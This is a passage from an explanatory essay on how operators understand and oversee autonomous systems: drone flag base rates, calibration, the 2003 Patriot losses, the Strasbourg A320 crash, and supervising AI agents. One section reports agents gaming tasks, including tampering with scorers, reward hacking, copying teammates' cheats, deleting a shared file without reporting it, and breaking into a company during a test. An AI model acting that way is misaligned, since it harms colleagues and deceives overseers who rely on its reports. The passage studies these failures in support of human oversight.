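The observer's position matters too. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, point out that earlier methods assumed an observer who could see everything the robot did. A swing to the east is obvious on a map but may be hard to notice in the picture from the drone's camera. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, extends the same mathematics to deception, where a robot moves so that observers infer the wrong goal. This complicates military use, because an army might want the drone's path to be clear to its operator and misleading to the enemy, though both may be watching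 it.

An observer using Bayes' rule can compare only the goals they have thought of. Suppose the barracks lie beyond the farms, and the path so far has probability 0.9 if the drone is heading there. If all three goals were equally likely at the start, the probability of the eastern farm falls from 75% to 35%, and the barracks become the most likely goal at 53%. An operator who assumed that the drone was following its assignment would not have considered the barracks.

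The rule also helps in choosing a test of which objective the drone pursues. If the only traffic in the valley is at the barracks gate, a drone that searches properly and a drone that lingers for easy points will both spend the flight there. The operator learns nothing from that path because it is equally probable either way. The commander could instead park a truck under nets in the woods on a day when the gate is busy. If a properly searching drone would visit the woods with probability 0.9 and a lingering one with probability 0.1, a single visit would raise the probability of proper searching from 50% to 90%.

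### Agents that cheat on their assignments

Testers of AI agents set up situations like the truck in the woods, in which doing the job and appearing to have done it require different actions. The security company Gray Swan published one set of results in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

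| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The agents faced the same scenarios, so someone who knew only the assignments could not have told the model at the top of the table from the one at the bottom. The exact order near the top is uncertain. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan has a commercial interest, since it sells private tests to AI developers, although Faisal notes that it pays for the public ones itself. Neither the uncertainty nor the commercial interest comes close to explaining a gap of 62 percentage points.

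These rates show that agents often depart from an assignment, but not what they pursued instead. The agent that deleted the file may have been trying to clear space regardless of the consequences, or it may just have failed to check who was using the file. AISI's use of the word "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive, and AISI thinks some models may misunderstand what the rules allow. Investigators can sometimes say more about a particular case. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the evaluator METR, judged that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test were mainly trying to learn how the test's grading worked.

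Training on a score may encourage this behaviour, as it did in the invented case of the drone. Noqta reports that, on a benchmark released in May 2026, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in about 0.6% of tasks. A sibling model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching desired results, did so in 13.9%.

A stricter assignment helps somewhat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports tests in which telling agents not to cheat, with explicit penalties, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though it made four of the 22 models cheat more.

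The objective an agent pursues can also change with its surroundings while its assignment stays the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and the rate reached 94% when that cheat had been accepted. On a new problem with no teammates' submissions to copy, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An operator who runs such agents as a team therefore needs to know what they have seen one another do, as well as what each was told to do.

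## Knowing what the system can and cannot do

A drone that searches a valley exactly as ordered may still be bad at telling a fuel truck from a milk tanker. Its accuracy depends on where and when the commander uses it, so a claim about its ability means little without those conditions.

*Operating conditions* are the range of settings and inputs for which engineers designed and tested a system. For the drone, they might be daylight, dry weather, heights below 500 metres and the kinds of traffic found near the test range. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies report for the US Air Force, explains that performance figures are valid for operations only if the data behind them represent the conditions of use. The data have to be sound, meaning that each picture is a legitimate example of what the camera might record, and complete,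 meaning that together the pictures cover everything it might record. According to the report, completeness is much harder to achieve. An engineer can find a wrongly labelled picture by looking at it, but if milk tankers are missing from the data, there is no picture to look at.

Conditions in the field can differ from those in the tests in several ways. Snow may change how vehicles look. The vehicles may look the same but come in different proportions, as when the harvest fills the roads with tractors. The correct label for a vehicle may also change. If the enemy starts carrying fuel in milk tankers, the pictures will look the same as they did in the tests, but "civilian" will sometimes be the wrong label.

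### What a flag is worth

Suppose that in its trials the drone flagged 95% of the military vehicles it passed and wrongly flagged 2% of the civilian ones. The commander wants to know something else, which is how likely a flagged vehicle is to be military. If *p* is the share of military vehicles in the traffic, Bayes' rule gives:

P(military | flag) = 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*))

The answer depends heavily on *p*, as the figures for two valleys show. Each has 1,000 vehicles.

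| | 20 military vehicles | 200 military vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 19 | 190 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | about 20 | 16 |
| Flags that are right | 49% | 92% |
| All vehicles labelled correctly | 97.9% | 97.4% |

The software is the same in both valleys. If a commander sends a patrol after every flag, about half the patrols in the first valley will stop a farmer, while patrols in the second will rarely be wasted. The earlier figure of four wrong flags in a hundred would be true only where about a third of the vehicles are military, which may be normal on a test range but would be unusual on a country road.

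The last row of the table shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide. Overall accuracy is slightly higher in the valley where the flags are much less reliable. A drone that never flagged anything would score even higher there, at 98%, because it would be right about every civilian vehicle.

The 2% is also an average across different kinds of vehicle. Suppose the 980 civilian vehicles in the first valley are 880 cars and vans, of which the drone wrongly flags 1%, and 100 tractors and tankers, of which it wrongly flags nearly 11%. If harvest time brings the number of tractors and tankers to 300 and the number of cars and vans falls to 680, the drone will wrongly flag 4% of civilian vehicles, and only about a third of its flags will be right. A commander who knew only the average could not foresee this change.

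### Calibration

The drone's screen might show a confidence level, such as 90%, with each flag. *Calibration* is the match between stated or felt confidence and how often the system is right. If the drone is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the flags marked 90% will be right.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into bands by confidence, compare each band's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right, and average the differences, giving larger bands more weight:

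ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here *N* is the number of answers and *n*ₘ is the number in band *m*. Suppose the drone raises 100 flags. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 90%, and 45 of those (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 60%, and 28 (70%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13, which does not distinguish the drone's overconfidence in the first band from its underconfidence in the second.

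A system can be well calibrated without helping the operator find its errors. If the drone marked every flag in the first valley 49%, its calibration error would be close to zero, but the operator would have no idea which half to doubt. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes calibration, which concerns the average error rate, from discrimination, which concerns telling the right answers from the wrong ones. Researchers often measure discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For language models answering realistic factual questions, the paper finds values clustered between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers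 would mean withholding more than half of its correct answers too.

A system that is well calibrated in one place may be poorly calibrated in another. A drone that gave every flag 92% confidence would be well calibrated in the valley with 200 military vehicles but badly overconfident in the one with 20.

For AI agents, a single score leaves out even more. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) observes that the usual tests of calibration derive from tests of classifiers, which only have to pick a label. An agent has to decide repeatedly whether to act, gather more evidence, check its results or ask for help. Its final report could state the right level of confidence even though it had deleted a file that it should have asked about first.

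### Learning where the errors fall

An operator without a reliable confidence score has to learn which cases to doubt. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its *error boundary*. It differs from the line the drone draws between military and civilian vehicles. A tractor at noon and a tractor at dusk are both civilian, but they may fall on opposite sides of the error boundary. The operator has a mental model of where this boundary lies, and where that mental model is mistaken, the operator will either accept a wrong flag or reject a correct one.

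To study how people learn the boundary, the researchers built a game in which players inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. For each object, a player could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right verdict earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The researchers chose the defective objects at random so that players could learn when to trust Marvin but not how to do the inspection themselves.

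In one round of the game, Marvin was wrong about all small circles and nothing else. One player lost money on a small red circle and began overriding Marvin on those, then lost more on small blue circles. Only after further losses did the player work out that the colour didn't matter. On average, players came closer to the best strategy as they played. They did better when one simple rule described the errors than when it took two, and generally did worse when the objects had more visible features.

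Whether players improved depended heavily on how random Marvin's mistakes were. Players still improved with time when Marvin made mistakes on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others. But when it also made mistakes on 15% of the other objects, the share of players choosing correctly stayed near half.

The drone's errors probably resemble those in the last condition, since it is often wrong about tractors at dusk and occasionally wrong in other cases. The players learned after every choice whether they had been right, but the operator often can't find out, because many of the vehicles the drone flags drive away. The researchers hired 25 people for each condition and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players, which may make learning look easier than it is. But an operator has months instead of one short game, and already knows something about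 tractors.

What an operator has learned about a system may stop being true when the developer updates the software. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor continues to trust its predictions for them.

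The researchers tested this with the same game. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who accepted everything would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average. Halfway through 150 rounds, they raised its accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but if it did, they did worse than people whose Marvin had never improved, because they had to relearn when Marvin was wrong and lost 16 cents with each mistake.

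Ordinary retraining often has this effect. The researchers trained programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set always improved overall performance, but the new versions were right on only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old ones had got right. Developers can reduce the problem by training with an extra penalty for new errors. A moderate penalty reduced accuracy only a little, while a strong one reduced it more. For the drone operator, a list of the vehicles that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong would probably be more useful than the new average.

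### How people misjudge language models

People can't try a language model on every kind of question, so they judge its error boundary from the answers they happen to see. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. They asked people recruited online how likely a model was to answer a particular question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgements, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to arithmetic.

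For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the first answer did not change people's expectations about the second. BERT, a small language model trained on the judgements, predicted whether people would change their minds about a new pair with an AUC of 0.81. Its predictions also suggest that people are more likely to change their estimates after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average predicted probabilities of 46% and 32%.

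Inferring from one success that someone can do similar or easier tasks works with people, but it can fail badly with a model. Llama-2, for example, correctly tracked which footballers had swapped positions in one puzzle but failed on another with almost the same wording. Vafa and colleagues point out that a more capable model can therefore do worse in use. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second can answer everything the first can and more, but a user who sees it handle multivariable calculus will probably also give it the easier single-variable problems and get wrong answers.

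To see whether real models had this problem, they scored eight of them against the beliefs that BERT predicted people would hold. A right answer scores *b*, the person's belief that the model will be right, and a wrong one scores α(1 − *b*). A higher α penalizes misplaced trust more, and each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). GPT-4 scored highest of the eight (0.569) when that threshold was 50%, but lowest (0.379) when it was 99%, where Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest (0.392).

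The evidence for this reversal is thin. The gap at the higher threshold is only 0.013, from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs are BERT's predictions of what people think after seeing a single answer, whereas someone who has used a model every day for a year has seen thousands.

A language model calculates a probability for each possible answer, but users normally see only its words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. In the study, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and, in most cases, an explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

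| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

These figures are for the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal numbers separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while people reading the explanations did only slightly better than chance. People were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. Some of this overconfidence may come from the design, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right. But a harder set of questions does not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

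Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Wording that expressed doubt, such as "I am not sure", made them less confident. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, apparently because they knew too little about the subjects to replace an answer they doubted. The drone's operator, by contrast, can respond to doubt by sending the drone back for another look.

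Companies have long since replaced all the models in these two studies, so the scores are a poor guide to where a current model fails. The findings about readers, such as the effect of a long explanation, may well last longer. People still need to judge the answers newer models give. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* reports that most frontier models seldom decline to answer, so they answer more questions but also make many false statements.

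### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that can fire at aircraft and missiles with very little human involvement. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, certainly destroying eight and probably the ninth. Patriot also shot down two friendly jets during the invasion, killing three aircrew.

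The Board's figures are a real example of the problem in the first valley. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged. The two losses amount to about one in 20,000 sorties, which would look like an excellent result in a trial. But American Patriot units fired on only 11 targets, and two of those (18%) were friendly aircraft.

The first loss was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification request and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The symbol was the Tornado,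 which had begun its descent with a fault in its identification equipment that its crew didn't know about.

Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and its failure to answer identification signals. The programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the British board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq actually had. The board also found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because its path was changing. The crew had no reason to expect this, because they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

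American investigators put more weight on the Tornado's equipment. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the mistake to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the transponder had failed and that the crew had followed the rules, but thought the rules were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. The crew was also isolated because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the board counted this isolation among the causes.

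John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who investigated the losses for the Army, reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying what it tracked. This information did not reach operator training or the crews' written procedures, and users went on believing that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Hawley leaves open whether the Army failed to tell users about the problem or told them and then did little about it. The inquiries are therefore better evidence of what the training left out than of what any individual soldier knew.

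The identification equipment's poor performance was even more widely known. The Defense Science Board wrote that it had appeared in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Crews had also lost some of the skills they needed to catch a mistake. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of their skill at tracking aircraft had "atrophied".

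The second loss, on 2 April, shows that knowing about one limit may not protect a crew from another. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that after the Tornado was lost, units began keeping their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Electromagnetic interference then caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one fired at once. When its missile found no ballistic missile, it homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18.

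Central Command gives a different account. According to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and the coordination centre made the same mistake. The difference matters for training because a crew that has learned to check whether a missile on the screen might be a jet has not necessarily learned to check whether anything is there.

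### Teaching limits, and the limits nobody has found

Testers had found a serious limit in Patriot, but trainers had not taught it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers pass on what they learn from testing in short descriptions of how a system performs on particular groups of cases. The drone's manual might say that the drone wrongly flags about one tractor or tanker in nine. An operator could read that in a few seconds, whereas Bansal's players had to pay for each mistake that taught them something similar.

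Operators also need to practise with failures. Hawley reports that the Army added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training and now teaches crews how to question the system's classifications, although it has not lengthened training by much. The Defense Science Board, which Hawley quotes, went further and recommended exercises with "unbriefed surprises". This makes sense, because a crew that has rehearsed only the two known accidents may learn to recognise only those.

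Training people to doubt a system has drawbacks, especially when they have only a minute to act and some of the missiles it reports are real. After the second loss, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took the units out of the fight, since a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came after that.

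A system could also warn its users when it is near its limits. DAIS's *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a summary of British and American defence research, recommends systems that reveal what they do not know as well as what they do. The drone might display "unfamiliar vehicle" instead of giving every picture one of two labels. But the warning software can fail in the same conditions as the flagging software. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) calls for research on how to show people that a system is near its limits when the system itself cannot detect this.

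Testing can't find every limit in advance. Suppose the drone makes no mistakes on 300 pictures of vehicles in snow. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of it making no mistakes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so testers can be fairly confident that the rate in those conditions is below 1%. To be as confident about every combination of ten vehicle types, five kinds of weather, four times of day and three heights, they would need 600 × 300 = 180,000 pictures. They still wouldn't know how the drone performs in a sandstorm, which wasn't one of the five kinds of weather.

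The National Academies' committee on testing makes the same point about rare events and situations that have not yet arisen, for which only simulation can supply data. Engineers can add simulated sandstorms once someone has thought of them, but the committee warns that identifying the gaps is very difficult. When a gap is discovered in the field, engineers usually retrain the system on the new cases, which produces a new version that needs testing again. The commander can still reduce the danger from undiscovered limits by using the drone only in places similar to those where it was tested, and by requiring a second source before anyone acts on a flag.

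## Knowing what the system is doing now and will do next

Once the drone is in the air, the operator has to keep track of where it is, what it is doing and what it will do in the next few minutes. This knowledge goes out of date quickly. An operator who looks away for two minutes to answer the radio may turn back to find the drone over a different road. Its path gives some clues, especially if its designers made its movements easy to interpret, but does not show how much battery is left.

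The engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness divides such knowledge into three levels. A person first perceives the relevant facts, then comprehends what they mean together, and then projects what will happen next. A drone operator who reads that the battery is at 30% has perceived a fact. If the operator also notices that the drone is 12 kilometres from base, with a headwind on the way back, they can comprehend that it must turn round soon and project that it will not reach the trucks on the northern road. People can fail at any level, and a larger battery symbol will not help an operator who read the number but didn't connect it with the wind.

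### What a screen can show

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), Chen, Procci and colleagues used Endsley's theory to work out what a military robot's screen should show. Their model, SAT, has three levels of information.

| Level | What the operator sees | On the drone's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current state, goal and proposed action | "Searching. Next: vehicle 14, 600 metres north-east" |
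| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it took into account | "Nearest vehicle not yet examined. Staying below 500 metres for the camera" |
| 3 | The outcome it projects, and how uncertain that is | "Arrival in 40 seconds. 70% chance of a clear view. Effect of mist unknown" |

In Endsley's theory, each level depends on the one below it. Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information and suggest that an operator with little time may need only the first and third. Nobody had tested this suggestion when Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the research for Australia's defence science agency in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

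Chen and colleagues do not expect that showing the operator more information will always increase trust. If the screen reveals that the drone often loses sight of vehicles in woodland, the operator should trust the drone less there. The researchers care about what the operator does with the drone's advice. Accepting good advice is proper use, rejecting good advice is disuse, and accepting bad advice is misuse. They also allow for an operator who rightly rejects bad advice but replaces it with another wrong choice.

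### Experiments with fuller displays

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked people to play the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. Participants also received messages about the commander's wishes and the latest intelligence, and in three out of eight missions this outside information made the agent's recommendation wrong.

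Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. One showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and coverage of the vehicles. The fullest also showed what the agent was unsure about, such as how fog would affect speed. Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and the improvement at each step, which together determine the first row below. The last column weights the two rates by the experiment's ratio of five good recommendations to three bad ones.

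| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | All decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who accepted Plan A every time would have been right in 62.5% of the missions, and people who saw only the plans did little better. Seeing the agent's reasons helped people both accept good advice and reject bad advice, perhaps because a list of what the agent had considered made it easier to notice what it had left out. Information about uncertainty mainly helped people reject bad advice. Neither workload nor response time increased, although Mercado and colleagues note that both had increased in earlier research.

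The experiment favoured fuller displays in three ways. The agent's recommendations were sometimes wrong, but the information supporting them was always accurate. Participants who rejected Plan A had only one alternative, so they could not replace it with a worse plan of their own. Bad advice was also common. If only one recommendation in 50 were wrong and people accepted and rejected advice at the same rates, showing uncertainty would improve their decisions by about 2 percentage points instead of 6.5.

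More information can also do harm. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues that Bhaskara describes, people guided a convoy while an agent recommended route changes. When the screen gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, people accepted fewer wrong recommendations. When it also showed that the fog report was an hour old, most of this improvement disappeared. The age of the report was one more fact to take in, and people still had to work out whether the fog had lifted. People gave the display with reasons alone the lowest usability score, even though they accepted the fewest wrong recommendations when using it.

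People can also make better choices without knowing more about what is going on. None of the five experiments that Bhaskara reviewed measured whether people's mental models had improved, and only one measured situation awareness. In that one, a simulated robot accompanied a squad of soldiers. The researchers paused the simulation at obstacles and asked participants about the robot's status, its reasons and the likely results of its actions. Participants answered the questions about reasons and results best when the screen showed predicted outcomes, but this advantage was no longer clear when the screen also showed uncertainty.

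Other findings are also mixed. *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) found that the display affected situation awareness without changing workload. But in *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (2015), fuller information helped people calibrate their trust and did not support their situation awareness. A later review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes overall improvements in some studies and mixed results in others. The results may differ partly because researchers added different information to their displays. Mercado's fullest display added uncertainty, while Wright's added the age of a report, so the two experiments do not really test the same idea.

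Researchers also disagree about when operators should get this information. The National Academies describe one view, that systems that keep learning will make operators' mental models obsolete, so operators need on-screen explanations as they work. The opposing view is that people in combat are too busy to read explanations and should learn about the system in training, briefings and reviews after the mission. The Patriot crew had about a minute to identify the Tornado, which left little time to study a list of reasons. But some information is useful only during the mission, such as how much battery the drone will have left at four o'clock, which its operator can't learn from a briefing.

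The problem gets harder when one person supervises hundreds of machines. In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions*, Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) gave a single operator four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group looked for possible sites within 500 metres and chose the best one, as a swarm of bees chooses a new hive. It then searched again from there. The operator could influence the choice and had to keep two groups from moving to the same site.

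The researchers compared two decision-making methods for the drones and two displays, one showing every drone and the other showing each group as a single symbol. The group display had done better in an earlier evaluation, but no combination of method and display was best on every measure. Roundtree and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people predicted where a swarm would go. People predicted most accurately with two of the four displays tested, an ellipse drawn around the swarm and a display of every member's position and heading. Leaving out the individuals therefore seems to reduce the accuracy of these predictions very little, though it would matter more if the operator had to notice that one drone had broken away.

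### Mode confusion and the Strasbourg crash

A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input. A person who knows exactly what each mode does can still be wrong about which one is active. This error is called mode confusion. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots and cockpit computers in the 1990s, argued that every added mode gives pilots more to keep track of, especially if the computer can change modes without a command. Suppose the drone switches from search mode to return mode whenever its radio link weakens. An operator who knows this rule may still see the drone flying south and assume it is on its way to the next vehicle when it is returning.

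Mode confusion may have caused the crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 on the night of 20 January 1992. The plane hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to *Airbus A320-111*, the FAA's account of the accident, pilots could tell the autopilot to descend at a chosen angle or at a chosen vertical speed. They set either value with the same knob and read it in the same window, and a button switched between the two modes. The captain had briefed an angle of 3.3 degrees, which would have appeared as "-3.3". In vertical-speed mode, "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

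The plane descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800. It hit the mountain about 45 seconds later, having lost roughly 2,400 feet rather than the 600 it would have lost at the normal rate.

The French inquiry never established the reason with certainty. In its chapter *Direct Causes of the Accident*, the Commission of Investigation considered it "quite probable" that the crew had misunderstood the mode or set the wrong value, and very improbable that the control unit was faulty. In any of these cases, the crew also failed to notice that the plane was descending four times too fast, with its nose abnormally low and its speed increasing.

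The FAA says that an indication of the active mode would have appeared near the number in the window, and that the main flight display also showed the mode, but the pilots apparently did not take it in. A late change of approach had suddenly given them a lot to do, and the Commission found that both were concentrating on lining up with the runway. They communicated little and skipped many of the required call-outs. The plane also had no system to warn the pilots that they were nearing the ground.

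The captain had 8,806 hours of flying experience but only 162 on the A320, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). Less than seven weeks earlier, on another A320, he had noticed the aircraft descending at 5,000 feet per minute and overridden the autopilot. That suggests he could recognise a dangerous descent when he was paying attention to it.

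Airbus A320 displays now show the vertical speed as "-3300", which is much harder to mistake for "-3.3". This change does not address other kinds of mode confusion. In Hawley's account, for example, the second Patriot loss followed from an order given while a battery was in automatic mode.

### Agents that work for hours or in teams

An AI agent that works through the night might take 2,000 steps, such as opening files, searching the web and running code. Someone who spent ten seconds on each would need five and a half hours to check them all. Checking ten such agents would take more than two days without a break.

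People therefore tend to do something else and come back when the agent has finished. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another checked the agent's work at first but stopped after seeing that it did a good job. Those who keep watching have to divide their attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users must pursue their own goals while also approving the agent's actions, judging their safety and foreseeing their consequences.

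Better displays may help somewhat. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents an interface for following and correcting fleets of agents. A small user study suggests the interface makes the agents' activity easier to observe, but the paper does not test how well people can steer a fleet with it in real time.

An operator who returns to a finished task relies on the log of the agent's steps or on a summary, and both can mislead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a technology company run three tasks at once with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

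Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three arrived at the right answer. Participants could not notice an error and be unable to correct it in Mercado's task, where they chose between two plans.

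The log recorded much of what participants needed, but they found it long and repetitive. A summary is easier to read because it leaves things out, but it may omit a guess the agent made to fill a gap, a source it did not open, or information it could not find. If the drone's summary said "valley searched, 14 vehicles flagged", the commander would not learn that fog had hidden the northern road. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem. It tests whether monitors can find important choices that an agent did not point out to the user, including assumptions and departures from instructions, and locate the evidence for them.

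Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues next tested three kinds of summary, again with 12 people, who had to decide whether the agent's answers were correct. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants identified wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist.

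Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of this difference. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. Several accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. An agent can take sensible steps and still misread a price on the last page. Some participants, though, found the checklist hard to relate to what the agent had done, and checking took longer with it.

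The researchers then built an interface around the checklist and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident than before that the agent was right. These estimates are rough with so few people, but the increase in misplaced confidence is worrying in a tool meant to catch mistakes.

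Dissanayake and colleagues found similar overconfidence in a larger experiment. They asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment exposed the problem. In the remaining two, it had a defect but passed the checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions.

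Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The success rate rose from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The time people spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they had caught the defect than their confidence was. Tasks took an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught it and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time may have gone on repairing the code. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged reviewers by how busy they looked could therefore reward those who miss more defects.

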